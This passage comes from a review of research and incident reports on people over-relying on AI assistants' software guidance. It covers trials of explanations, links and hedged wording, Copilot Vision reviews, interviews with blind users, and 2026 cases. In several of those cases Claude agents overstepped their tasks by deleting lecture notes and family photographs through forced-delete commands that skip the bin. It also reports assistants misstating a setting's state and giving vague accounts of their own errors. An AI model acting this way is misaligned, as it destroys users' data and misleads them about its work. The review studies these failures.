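Links raised agreement with right answers by about six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten. With Theta right half the time, people scored best with links alone (52.6% correct, against 51.5% with links and an explanation). If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 95% of the time, they would score about 71% with links alone and 77% with both. The two scores would be equal at an accuracy of about 57%. So adding an explanation to the links would probably raise the average score with any good assistant, but also make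 people less likely to reject its remaining errors.

Only 119 of the 308 participants clicked any links. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click them and about 20% for those who had no links. Careful people may be more likely to click, which could explain part of the difference. People who clicked were still wrong nearly two-thirds of the time, although the links were genuine and mostly accurate.

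Links also made people more confident in their own answers, even when those answers followed Theta's mistakes. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an earlier and much smaller experiment, found something similar. People judged claims with the help of retrieved text, AI explanations or both. When they judged wrongly, their average confidence was still above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

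An explanation made people much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta gave a wrong answer without explanation or links, 65% of participants wrote one. With an explanation, only 28% did. This could cause problems in software, where people often recover by asking again, as the trials of AskEase showed.

Asking again may not help if the assistant has no new information. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Its first answer was wrong 13 times, and in nine of those cases the participant ended up agreeing with it. Participants then repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up requests, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. A follow-up request to AskEase, by contrast, gave the model new information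 about what the user had just done.

Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. Theta's answer about South America, for example, stated that more than two-thirds of the population lived in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. The researchers expected most people to be able to spot the contradictions, but people still agreed with 70% of these answers, compared with 83% when a wrong explanation was consistent. Some of the gap may come from the questions themselves, because the contradictions arose by accident and affected only three questions.

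### When an explanation helps

The experiment *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also found that explanations made people more willing to accept advice. Its 240 participants judged whether used cars were overpriced, with AI advice that was correct 75% of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but did not measurably change how often people rejected wrong advice.

These results look different from those of Kim and colleagues, who reported an increase for wrong answers too. But in both experiments, agreement rose more for right answers than for wrong ones, and the rise for wrong answers was too small to establish on its own. Neither experiment showed that explanations helped people recognise a mistake. In the car experiment, people scored higher with explanations mainly because they followed an adviser that was usually right. Accepting all of its advice would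 have given them a score of 75%, but the best group scored only 66.9%.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also tested whether people use agreement as evidence. Some participants saw the overall advice along with two separate AI assessments, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. When the two assessments matched, showing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. The advice was no more reliable when the assessments matched than when they differed. Both came from the same model, so they could share the same mistake. An in-interface assistant could mislead people in the same way if its written step, picture and highlight all come from one wrong guess about which button to press.

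Explanations seem to have helped more in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), which followed 23 experienced quiz players through 24 matches. In part of each match, a team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then chose a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, and their final answers were right 82% of the time. When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

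In one case, an AI teammate agreed with the players' answer and stated 95% confidence. Another, System 1, gave a different answer with 80% confidence and cited the text of the question. One player said, "I trust [System 1's] citation more", and the team switched to System 1's answer, which was right.

This evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment because Gor and colleagues did not vary the explanations. An AI that understands a question may both cite the right clue and give the right answer. The study's analysis also suggests that an explanation's appearance could mislead players. They tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording, but an explanation for a wrong answer can do both. Whether an explanation showed an understanding of the question was one of the best guides to whether the answer was right.

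Checking the facts in an explanation helps more when those facts settle the question, as when a quiz clue rules out an answer or a highlighted route runs through a wall in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes. Participants in the car experiment had the photographs and specifications, so they could check what an explanation mentioned. But a car can have exactly the mileage the AI describes and still be overpriced, so whether people can check the facts doesn't fully explain why the studies' results differ.

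Expertise may also explain part of the difference, since an experienced quiz player can tell which clue matters and a newcomer may not be able to. The quiz players also learned the score as they went along and got better at choosing between their AI teammates, whereas participants in the car experiment never learned whether they had been right. To separate these causes, a controlled experiment would have to give newcomers and experts the same answers, with and without decisive evidence.

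For the customer list, the assistant could explain that the Sort command is in the Data menu. That is true and easy to check, but it does not tell the beginner whether the names will move with the amounts. The assistant would expose the mistake by explaining that only the second column is selected, so the names will stay where they are, but it is unlikely to write this if it has misunderstood how the sort works.

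### Longer answers and stated confidence

Readers may take a long answer as a sign that the assistant knows its subject. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) tested this with multiple-choice and short-answer questions. The study had 301 participants, according to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment. Longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate, and did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

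The researchers measured two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in an answer and the model's internal confidence, which is roughly the probability it assigns to that answer. If the model's confidence averages 60% and people's averages 80%, the gap is 20 points. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people's confidence and the model's internal confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence.

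The discrimination gap matters more to users following instructions, because calibrated trust alone would not help them identify which steps to reject. Wording that conveys the model's confidence can help them choose only if the model is less confident when it is wrong.

The confidence scores in the quiz matches did not meet this condition. When teams chose an answer mainly by the scores, they were right only 52.3% of the time. In one question, players had to find the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI made an arithmetic mistake and answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Different people built the two AIs, so their percentages were not on a common scale. A user who compares the confidence of two software assistants faces the same problem.

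Ordinary phrases also have large effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people decided whether to rely on an AI's answer to a trivia question after seeing only how it began:

| How the answer began | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

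All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that about 25 people judged each phrase. If so, the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" is only four people and may be due to chance. The difference between 4% and 92% is far too large to be chance. Two-thirds of people also relied on "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular level of confidence, so people can believe an assistant that doesn't claim to be sure.

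These people did not see a full answer, which might have given them other reasons to accept or reject it. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested uncertain wording in a more realistic setting. Its 404 participants answered medical questions, and those with AI help could also consult other sources. When the AI began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. An exploratory analysis suggests that they followed fewer wrong answers, though some over-reliance remained.

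Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This doesn't establish that first-person wording works better, because the difference between the two may be chance. Yazan and colleagues report that people with AI help in this experiment also checked other sources less than people without it, and were less accurate overall. Uncertain wording reduced the harm from wrong answers, but people would still have been more accurate without the AI.

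An assistant that hedges every step may do more harm than good. If a user receives 80 right steps and 20 wrong ones, and hedging makes her reject an extra 10% of each, she avoids two wrong steps but loses eight right ones. Hedging is more useful when limited to steps that are likely to be wrong, and marking doubtful parts of an answer in colour is based on the same idea.

Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants' confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence the AI expressed. The effect persisted after the AI was removed. Someone who has used a very confident assistant may therefore be less cautious later, even when working alone.

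### Giving up "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people in all, in which participants could decline to answer. Many other experiments make people choose an answer, so they test only whether people follow the AI. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

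In *I put ChatGPT to the test*, Tom's Guide attributes what appears to be this study to Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, but the study's three authors work in Paris, Rome and Milan.

The table shows how often people declined to answer, first without AI and then with it. In the last three experiments, half the participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

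| Experiment | People | No money at stake | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI, on request | 314 | 36% → 6% | not tested |
| Saved AI answers, on request | 310 | 44% → 3% | not tested |
| Same, with confidence ratings | 812 | 17% → 1% | 21% → 2% |
| Same, with reminders of the payment | 843 | 32% → 2% | 41% → 8% |
| AI answer shown automatically | 853 | 35% → 1% | 39% → 7% |

Accuracy also fell. When no money was at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it, so the wrong advice must have replaced some answers they would otherwise have got right. Where the researchers measured confidence, it rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100.

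In the experiment with payment reminders, money made people somewhat more careful. They asked for AI advice on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3, and their accuracy with AI available rose from 11% to 16%, still below the accuracy of about 27% for people without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was almost always wrong. But participants didn't know that, and under the payment rule, following the AI made sense for anyone who thought it was more likely right than wrong. Someone who expected it to be right three times out of four would expect to gain five cents per question. The results are better evidence that people overestimated the AI's knowledge of film details than that they stopped reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test an AI that is usually right. Several stronger models often got the easier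 questions right, though all failed on the hardest one.

Earlier research at the Wharton School included both right and wrong AI advice but did not measure whether people declined to answer. According to ProPakistani's *AI is Making People 3x More Stupid But 2x More Confident*, the study's 1,372 participants accepted the AI's recommendation 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was deliberately wrong.

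People can also become overconfident when AI helps them. Koch describes two studies by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants, on problems from a law-school admission test. In the first study, AI assistance raised people's scores by about three points, but they overestimated their scores by about four points.

The experiment in which the AI's answer appeared automatically most closely resembles software that offers unrequested advice. A user who would otherwise leave an unfamiliar privacy setting alone may change it because a suggestion appears beside it. But declining a quiz question has little consequence, while a user who declines to follow a step may be unable to finish her work, so she may go ahead even when she has doubts.

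### Who the advice comes from

People might check an assistant less when it comes from the company that made the program. They could reasonably assume that Microsoft's assistant will answer Excel questions well, and it may have access to better documentation than a general chatbot. That would partly justify checking less, but users would still be more likely to miss the mistakes it still makes.

It is unknown whether people check such assistants less. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed evidence on assistants that speak for an organisation, such as a shop's chatbot or an employer's help tool, and found few direct studies. They distinguish scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking) from verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). All 18 studies in their table cover reliance, but only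 six cover verification and two cover scepticism. So if people follow a company's assistant more often, most of these studies could not show whether they didn't suspect an error or looked for one and missed it.

Other research gives some reason to think the source matters. Koch describes an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which just knowing that advice came from an AI could lead people to over-rely on it in risky decisions, even when it conflicted with other information or their own interests. The experiment did not compare a familiar company's AI with anyone else's.

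In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, half of the participants used a warm chatbot and half used a neutral one. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more if it was warm, but whether they checked its answers depended mainly on what they already thought about chatbots.

Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check, so if a company's name makes people trust its assistant more, they may also check it less. This is a guess about brands based on differences between people. A direct test would show two groups the same wrong instruction, tell one group that it came from the program's own assistant and the other that it came from an unrelated chatbot, and record whether people opened the help pages before following it.

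How people check an assistant's answer may matter as much as whether they check it. Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted another AI tended to answer more accurately, while those who opened more ordinary web pages did not. A second AI may be less reliable for checking where a control is on a screen, since the models in *ConClick* often chose the same wrong button. People who understood chatbots better also did better when the chatbot was wrong, so understanding the assistant may help even someone who knows little about the subject.

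### Trying a step and undoing it

Software has an advantage over a quiz, because the user can often try a step, look at the result and undo it. Most people in the experiment with links never opened one, but a program shows the result of a step whether or not the user chose to check. Users are therefore likely to notice a missing menu item or a plainly wrong result, however confident the assistant's wording.

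People also seem able to revise their confidence after doing a task. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes experiments in which people and chatbots predicted how well they would do on tasks such as identifying drawings. Both tended to be overconfident, but only the people adjusted their estimates when asked afterwards how they had done. A user who has just tried a step may therefore judge the result better than the assistant that recommended it. But the people in these experiments were judging their own performance on quiz-like tasks, and a new user may not know what a successful result looks like.

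The beginner who sorts one column sees the amounts in the right order and has no reason to press Undo. A long explanation could make this worse by leaving her more confident and less likely to ask another question, much as the side panel's detailed reasoning persuaded some people in the DOMSteer experiment.

An assistant could make the trial more informative by predicting something the user can see, such as "After the sort, Abbott should still owe 310." The user can check this without understanding how sorting works, and if Abbott now owes 45, she can undo the sort before making a chart or sending an invoice. This would expose the mistake even if the assistant sincerely described the wrong steps, provided it had read the original list correctly. None of these experiments tested this kind of explanation.

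A link to a help page is less decisive, because the page may describe the command as it works in a different version of the program and cannot show what is selected in the user's file. But the user can compare the page with the assistant's instruction, and the quiz results suggest that some people would.

When a step's effect is hidden or permanent, trying it can't replace checking the assistant's guidance. Undo will not bring back an email or a payment, and a wrong privacy setting may look the same as the right one. For these steps, the user is nearly like someone answering a quiz question, with only the assistant's wording and what she already knows or can look up to go on.

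## Reports from ordinary use: product reviews, interviews and incidents

When people use an assistant at home or at work, no researcher tells them afterwards which steps were wrong. Some find out when text they tried to enlarge stays small or a file disappears, and a few of them write about it. Their accounts include losses that no experimenter would inflict on participants, such as money and years of photographs, but they can't be used to estimate how common these losses are.

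### An advertisement with a wrong answer in it

On 12 November 2025, Microsoft posted a 42-second advertisement on X in which a YouTuber, UrAvgConsumer, asked Copilot for help with small text. Windows Latest's *Microsoft's Copilot ad deleted after realizing Copilot made mistakes in the demo* and Windows Central's *Baffling Microsoft ad shows Copilot AI incorrectly identifying Windows 11 setting* describe the exchange:

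1. He opened the Windows settings and told Copilot that he wanted bigger text. Copilot highlighted the Display section.
2. He asked where to click next. Copilot highlighted Scale and explained that it changes the size of text, apps and other parts of the screen.
3. He asked which percentage to choose. Copilot recommended 150%, which was already the current value.
4. He ignored this and chose 200%.

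Viewers objected at once. X users attached a correction, called a Community Note, explaining that Windows has a separate text-size setting under Accessibility that enlarges only text. Microsoft deleted the post after Windows Latest reported the mistake.

One of Copilot's two mistakes was easier to notice than the other. Anyone could see that choosing 150% would do nothing, because the screen already showed that value. Windows marks one scale value as recommended for each display, and Copilot may have repeated that label, though neither outlet suggests this. To notice that Scale was the wrong setting, the user had to know that the text-size setting exists, and nothing in either account suggests that the YouTuber did. Viewers familiar with Windows corrected the advice.

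Scale does make text bigger, and Copilot described its effect correctly. Someone with poor eyesight might also prefer the bigger buttons. But less fits on the screen, and a user who has never heard of the other setting can't weigh that drawback.

The video is weak evidence of how people behave, since the man in the advertisement may be following a script. It is better evidence of how carefully the assistant's advice is checked, because Microsoft could choose what to publish and still released a demonstration in which the last piece of advice was useless.

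Windows Latest then tried the task itself. The man in the video says "Hey Copilot", but to get highlights the user must also turn on Copilot Vision, which lets the assistant see the screen. With Vision on, Copilot struggled at first and later gave the right directions. The site counts this as a success, but its testers already knew where the text-size setting was, so they knew when to keep asking. A user who didn't know would probably have stopped at the first answer that looked reasonable.

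### Reviewers who knew the right answer

Journalists had seen Copilot Vision mark the wrong place before the advertisement appeared. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Desperately Wants Users To Talk to Their Windows PCs* describes Microsoft's press demonstration for the October 2025 launch. The assistant quickly answered questions about a maths problem and a dress, but when asked for the controls that change image resolution in a Shopify account, it circled the wrong part of the page. According to the journalist's caption, the right controls were just above the circle, so a user who looked around might have found them.

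Windows Central's *I've tried Copilot Vision* gives a fuller account of the version that Microsoft first released in the United States. The reviewer, Mauro Huculak, who writes Windows guides for a living, opened Notepad and asked how to change its default font. Copilot sent him to the View menu, which has no such option. The font setting is on Notepad's settings page, which opens from the Edit menu or the gear button. Copilot reached the right answer by elimination and said it had confused two versions of Notepad. Huculak could not remember any version with font settings under View, so that explanation may also have been wrong.

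He then asked Copilot to install the latest system updates. It correctly recognised that he was in the Settings app, directed him to Windows Update and highlighted the right button, "Check for updates".

His third, less common request was to turn off the Windows feature that can upload updates from his computer to other people's. Copilot first gave him general instructions for updating. When he reworded the question, it interpreted the request correctly but told him he had already turned the feature off, though he had not touched anything.

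This was the most harmful of the three answers, even though it didn't involve a missing menu or a misplaced highlight. A user who hears that a setting is off will close the window, and the computer will keep uploading with no sign on the screen. Huculak noticed because he knew what he had clicked and what the setting should look like afterwards. He concluded that the assistant may be of little use to people who don't already have some understanding of what they want to do, and pointed out that Microsoft designed it mainly for non-technical users.

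For The Verge's review, the harshest, *Talking to Windows’ Copilot AI makes a computer feel incompetent*, Di Benedetto (2025) spent a week asking Copilot the questions from Microsoft's television advertisements. Several of his tests involved recognising objects. One advertisement shows Copilot identifying a microphone in a video as a HyperX QuadCast 2S, but in his tests it named an older QuadCast once and a different company's microphone twice.

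In his most informative test, he showed Copilot a photograph of a cave and asked, "How do I go there?" Copilot never identified the place in about 20 tries. About a third of the time, it gave directions for finding the image file on his computer, and once it said an icon was third on the taskbar when it was fourth. He then renamed the file to mention Grand Cayman, and Copilot told him how to book a flight there. When he renamed it again with a made-up title about crystal caves in New Jersey, Copilot told him about a cave in New Jersey.

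The assistant had been relying on the file name, though its answer sounded as if it came from the picture. Many labels in programs can mislead in the same way, such as "Final" on a worksheet that someone has since replaced. The user can't tell from the answer whether the assistant looked at the contents or only at the name.

Di Benedetto tested ordinary software guidance less. In Lightroom, a photo editor, Copilot gave generic tips and read out the settings too quickly to follow. In a spreadsheet, it calculated some percentages correctly but repeatedly misread clearly visible scores. He concluded that it failed at everything he asked it to do, though by his own account it got those percentages right. Pixel Envy's *Testing Microsoft’s Copilot Ads* went further, treating his review alone as proof that the features don't work as advertised.

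Other write-ups were more favourable. One reposted by Gondola praises the highlights for pointing to the right spot, and advises users to tell Copilot when it gets something wrong, because it will apologise and fix the problem. That worked for Huculak in Notepad, but it can't work for someone who believes the setting is already off and so doesn't notice the mistake.

All of these reviews date from 2025 or describe versions from that year, and models have improved a great deal since then, so the reviews are a poor guide to how often Copilot is wrong now. Microsoft also wants Copilot to do more, and in November 2026 it showed Copilot diagnosing a fault on a PC. In *Copilot is about to become Windows 11’s AI tech support*, Endicott (2026) thought this could actually be useful. But a demonstration can't replace a retest, as the text-size video showed. Users may also find it harder to spot a wrong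 diagnosis, because a person who asks what is wrong with a computer usually can't recognise the right answer.

### Checking every step by ear

Huculak could see at a glance that a menu had no font option. A blind person using a screen reader would have to go through the menu and listen to each item to check.

Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, interviewed 14 blind people aged 33 to 73, for 45 to 60 minutes each, about how they get help with computer problems. All of them used AI tools every day. Twelve used ChatGPT and four used Gemini, including two who used both. Because these are general chatbots, most of the advice worked like advice from a side panel.

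Participants reported being given menu paths, buttons and settings that did not exist, and made-up links to tutorials. One man followed instructions for changing a setting in JAWS, a screen reader for Windows, but nothing happened. "I repeated it two or three times thinking maybe I missed something," he said, before concluding that the steps were wrong. Many participants in the 2024 study of SoftAIBot had also first suspected that they had made a mistake. The JAWS user had more reason to suspect this, because screen reader users can pass over a control without hearing it.

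Other failures came from mixing up programs. One participant asked about JAWS and got an answer that included steps for VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, which he had asked about in an earlier chat on his iPhone. He went through the menus repeatedly before he realised the mistake. Six of the 14 participants reported that details from old conversations had appeared in new answers. Seven complained that they had to describe their computer, browser and screen reader again each time. One woman said that if she forgot to mention Windows, she got instructions for a Mac.

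An assistant inside the program, such as AskEase, could avoid some of this because it can detect which program is open. But access to the screen doesn't guarantee usable instructions. Kodandaram and colleagues' participants often uploaded screenshots with their questions, and got instructions to click "the green button" or the one at the top right, even after they had explained that they were blind.

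Participants said the chatbots tended to recommend restarting, updating drivers or resetting to defaults when they had no good answer. This was the most ordinary advice and also the most dangerous. A reset is a nuisance for many people, but a blind user may have spent years adjusting speech, shortcuts and braille output. Resetting could remove the settings that make the computer usable, including those needed to repair it. One man who refused to do a reset said, "If it doesn't know, it should just say so."

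His refusal fits the cost-benefit account of checking. He could refuse without knowing whether the advice was right, because he knew the loss would be large if it was wrong. This knowledge is useful to newcomers because it concerns their own circumstances rather than the program. Refusing on this basis can also lead to under-reliance, since a reset is sometimes the correct repair.

Most instructions are less alarming than a reset, and whether users check those depends more on the time and effort involved. Participants had to carry out a step, wait for the screen reader to describe the result, and sometimes undo the step to be sure nothing else had changed. "I can't just, you know, glance and check if it worked," one woman said. Suppose a sighted person needs five seconds to check a step and a blind person needs a minute. Over ten steps, the blind person spends about nine minutes more on checking,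 even if every step is right. She has more reason to skip checks, and an error she misses will also take her longer to find and repair.

Long answers added to the work. Four participants said they had to listen through paragraphs of background, then rewind, to find the one action they needed. Five said the chatbot ignored requests for short numbered steps and put several actions into one sentence, so they forgot the later actions while carrying out the first.

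Participants usually went first to forums for blind computer users, where they trusted people who had solved the same problem, but listening to a thread of 20 posts could take 25 to 30 minutes. One man described a thread in which the first reply seemed to solve his problem, but according to the next it worked only on older versions, and another gave different steps for Windows 11. Forum advice can be as outdated as a chatbot's, but in this thread other people had posted corrections, which users would hear if they listened to the later replies.

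The interviews record what people remembered, and the researchers did not test the instructions that had failed. Some of the "non-existent" controls may therefore have existed in another version of the software, as the Zigzag option in PowerPoint did. Participants also had to be experienced with both forums and chatbots, so the study leaves out people who gave up on either. Nine of the 14 said bad experiences had made them limit their use of AI tools, although all of them still used one daily.

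Six participants were over 60, but Kodandaram and colleagues did not compare them with the younger ones. Older sighted people can see the result of a step, but those who came to computers late may be less sure what it should look like.

### Money and data lost by following advice

In *Copilot cost me $99 and blames Microsoft Programmers*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Peasel (2026) writes that he is 80 and had worked with Copilot for months on papers for several lawsuits. He called it Pilot, joked with it, and shared his screen so it could read hundreds of pages of bank statements. In March 2026, the version he used was no longer available. A different one, Copilot Chat, told him he could get the old one back by upgrading to Windows 11 Pro.

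By his account, he paid $99 and the feature did not return. Copilot Chat then told him that he had the wrong build of Windows. It had him get administrator rights and add code to system files, then look for an installation file that he could not find. He stopped when it finally told him to install another version of Windows. He reasoned that if Copilot could search his hard drive, it should have been able to open a PDF.

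This is one man's account, without a record of the chat, and he may have misunderstood some of what he was told. An AI-written answer appeared under his post 36 seconds later. It states that Microsoft's documentation gives no reason to expect the upgrade to restore the feature and does not support editing system files for this purpose. The answer is probably right about the $99 upgrade. It is less convincing when it traces the problem mainly to a paid Copilot licence for work, because Peasel describes clicking the glasses icon and paging through documents on a shared screen, which is how Copilot Vision works. If he had relied on this answer, he might have made a second unnecessary purchase.

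No step in his story looks absurd to someone who doesn't know how Microsoft sells Copilot. Paid editions of software often have extra features, and after the first payment, each new instruction offered a way to recover the money he had already spent. Months of friendly and apparently useful work may also have made him readier to agree, as the warm chatbot did with participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. He eventually caught the problem, without any special knowledge of Windows, by noticing that two things the assistant had told him did not fit together.

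A second report of harm offers much less evidence. *LLMs are not software support*, a discussion on the forum for the writing program Scrivener, opens with a plea to users not to ask ChatGPT for help. The writer had just helped someone who had spent a long time on a chatbot's suggestions, none of which related to the fault. Two questions and about five minutes then solved it. A later post complains about helping people who had asked AI first, and adds, "Permanently lost data this last time."

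That one line is the only evidence for the loss. It doesn't include the chatbot's name or the instruction it gave, and nobody in the discussion confirms it. The lost work could have been a chapter or a whole novel, and the person might have lost it even without the chatbot. Still, the first case shows that a chatbot's advice can do harm even when nothing is deleted. Someone with a broken program and a chatbot that writes fluently may try one irrelevant repair after another, and every repair changes something that the next helper will have to sort out.

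### The failures that reach other people

The helpers on the Scrivener forum have good reason to be tired of chatbots, but they see an unrepresentative sample, because people whose chatbot gave the right answer have no reason to visit the forum.

Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot about Scrivener in a year and 500 get bad advice. If one in ten of those 500 turns to the forum, the helpers there meet 50 people who asked AI first, all of whom got bad advice, even though 95% of users got what they needed. If chatbots then become twice as reliable and twice as many people use them, there will still be 500 failures and 50 visitors, so the helpers will see no improvement.

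The press selects in a similar way. It doesn't report that an assistant correctly highlighted "Check for updates". When an assistant fails in public, several outlets cover the same failure, as they did with the text-size advertisement, so a reader can easily mistake it for several separate failures.

Users also complain only about errors they notice, so the complaints are mostly about missing menus, steps that did nothing, and lost files. Someone who wrongly believes a privacy setting is off has no reason to report it. Huculak, an expert who was looking for mistakes, described the only error of this kind in these reports. The number of complaints may exaggerate how often assistants fail, and the complaints may still leave out many of the failures that matter most.

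Software makers are sometimes better placed to notice misleading guidance. The music-learning website Soundslice has a scanner that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that plays aloud. In a July 2025 blog post, its co-founder Adrian Holovaty described finding screenshots of ChatGPT conversations among the uploads that the scanner had failed to read. The screenshots contained guitar tablature typed in plain text, a format Soundslice had never supported. When he tried ChatGPT himself, he found that people were uploading the tablature because ChatGPT was telling them to create a Soundslice account and import it to hear it played.

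ChatGPT had given the new users a false idea of the product, and Soundslice looked bad when the import failed. Holovaty could have posted a notice telling visitors to ignore ChatGPT, but his company built the feature instead, which made ChatGPT's instruction correct. He had mixed feelings about developing software in response to misinformation.

His records are valuable because they include every failed upload, whether or not the user complained. They would still omit anyone who looked for the import option and gave up before uploading, and Soundslice could not see the conversations in which ChatGPT described the site correctly. To find out how often guidance fails, an assistant's maker would have to take a random sample of sessions, including those that ended without complaint, and compare each instruction with what the program did.

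### When an agent deletes the files

In each of the cases described so far, a person carried out the advice. In three cases from 2026, Anthropic's assistant Claude, running in agent mode, destroyed files that the user wanted to keep.

Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire* reports the best-known case, in which William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, gave Claude a routine job with page numbers and lost a year of lecture notes. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, reported a loss after he set Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, to tidy his wife's desktop. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* records this as an allegation. Rowe (2026) describes a smaller loss on his own website in *Claude deleted my file*.

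| User | What he asked for | What the agent destroyed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baude | New page numbers in his documents | A year of constitutional law notes and his current syllabus | Through Dropbox |
| Davidov | A tidy desktop, with temporary Office files deleted | A folder with about 15 years of family photographs | Through iCloud, with help from Apple |
| Rowe | A slide deck exported as a PDF into the same folder as its source | An older PDF with the same name | None |

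Baude had no chance to stop the deletion. *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго*, a short news item from the Russian radio station Говорит Москва, reports that he came back from lunch to find a message from Claude acknowledging the mistake. Peasel carried out dozens of steps himself and could have stopped at any of them, but at least at first he didn't know enough to see that he should. Baude would surely have recognised an instruction to delete his lecture notes as wrong, but he never saw one, so his expertise couldn't help.

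Over-reliance means something different when a person hands over a whole task. They accept the general idea that the agent can do it, which seems a fair assumption with page numbers, but they don't accept each step as they would when following instructions. The decision that mattered was giving the agent access to a folder when the user had no separate copy under their control, and most people make that decision before anything has gone wrong.

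Responsibility is clearest where the agent went beyond the request. Renumbering pages does not require deleting a syllabus, so the fault lies with the agent and the company that built it, even if a cautious user would have made a copy first. Responsibility is less clear in Davidov's case, because the request included deleting some files. The agent had to tell temporary files from valuable ones, and it had permission to use the commands that went wrong.

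The new PDF took its name from the source file, so the conversion script overwrote an older PDF with the same name. Rowe blames himself. He writes that his instruction was clear but that he had not thought carefully enough about what he was asking for.

He may be too generous. If he had exported the slides by hand, most programs would have prompted him before replacing the existing file, but the script didn't. Davidov's agent bypassed a similar safeguard. According to the message quoted by Futurism, its script ran a forced-delete command on the photo folder after treating it as a separate, empty folder. A person can recover a folder dragged to the bin, but that command skips the bin. Programmers built these safeguards for people who click, and an agent that works through scripts and typed commands can bypass them without anyone deciding that it should.

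Claude's messages promptly alerted Baude and Davidov that something had gone wrong, which bad advice rarely does. The message to Davidov is the more useful explanation because it includes a command and a folder, which an engineer could check. The message to Baude attributes the deletion to "my own carelessness", which doesn't identify a cause. A model can produce a plausible account of its own error as easily as a plausible instruction, and Huculak had reason to doubt the one he got about Notepad.

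The quick warning mattered because services such as Dropbox and iCloud usually keep deleted files for only a limited time, often about a month. Baude and Davidov were looking for their files within that period. Someone who clears out a folder on a chatbot's advice, believing it held only temporary files, may not look for the missing photographs until months later.

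## Trials of remedies: warnings, marked uncertainty and forced pauses

Claude promptly told Baude that it had deleted his lecture notes, but they were already gone. A remedy for over-reliance has to change what people do before they act on bad advice, without making them reject good advice. A trial should therefore report changes in both over-reliance and under-reliance.

How the two results balance depends on how often the assistant is right. Suppose a remedy lowers the over-reliance rate by *a* percentage points and raises the under-reliance rate by *b* points, and the assistant is right on a share *p* of its steps. In 100 steps, the number of correct decisions changes by

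(1 − p) × a − p × b.

Researchers usually make the AI wrong a quarter or half of the time so that they can observe enough mistakes, which makes remedies look better than they would with a good assistant. If a remedy reduces over-reliance by 20 percentage points but increases under-reliance by five, users make 7.5 more correct decisions per 100 steps with an assistant that is right half the time, but almost four fewer with one that is right 95% of the time. The two effects cancel out when the assistant is right 80% of the time.

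The formula gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. If following a wrong step is at least five times as harmful as rejecting a right one, this remedy is worthwhile even at 95%. That could easily be true of a payment or a deletion, but probably not of a choice of font.

### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before they accept advice. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI suggested a swap and gave its reasons. It was right on 75% of the questions. Some participants saw the advice at once, and others used one of these designs:

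- On demand: the advice appeared only if the person clicked a button.
- Update: the person answered alone, then saw the advice and could change the answer.
- Wait: the advice appeared after 30 seconds, during which a message said that the AI was processing the image.

The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them. It covers the choice of which ingredient to remove.

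| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

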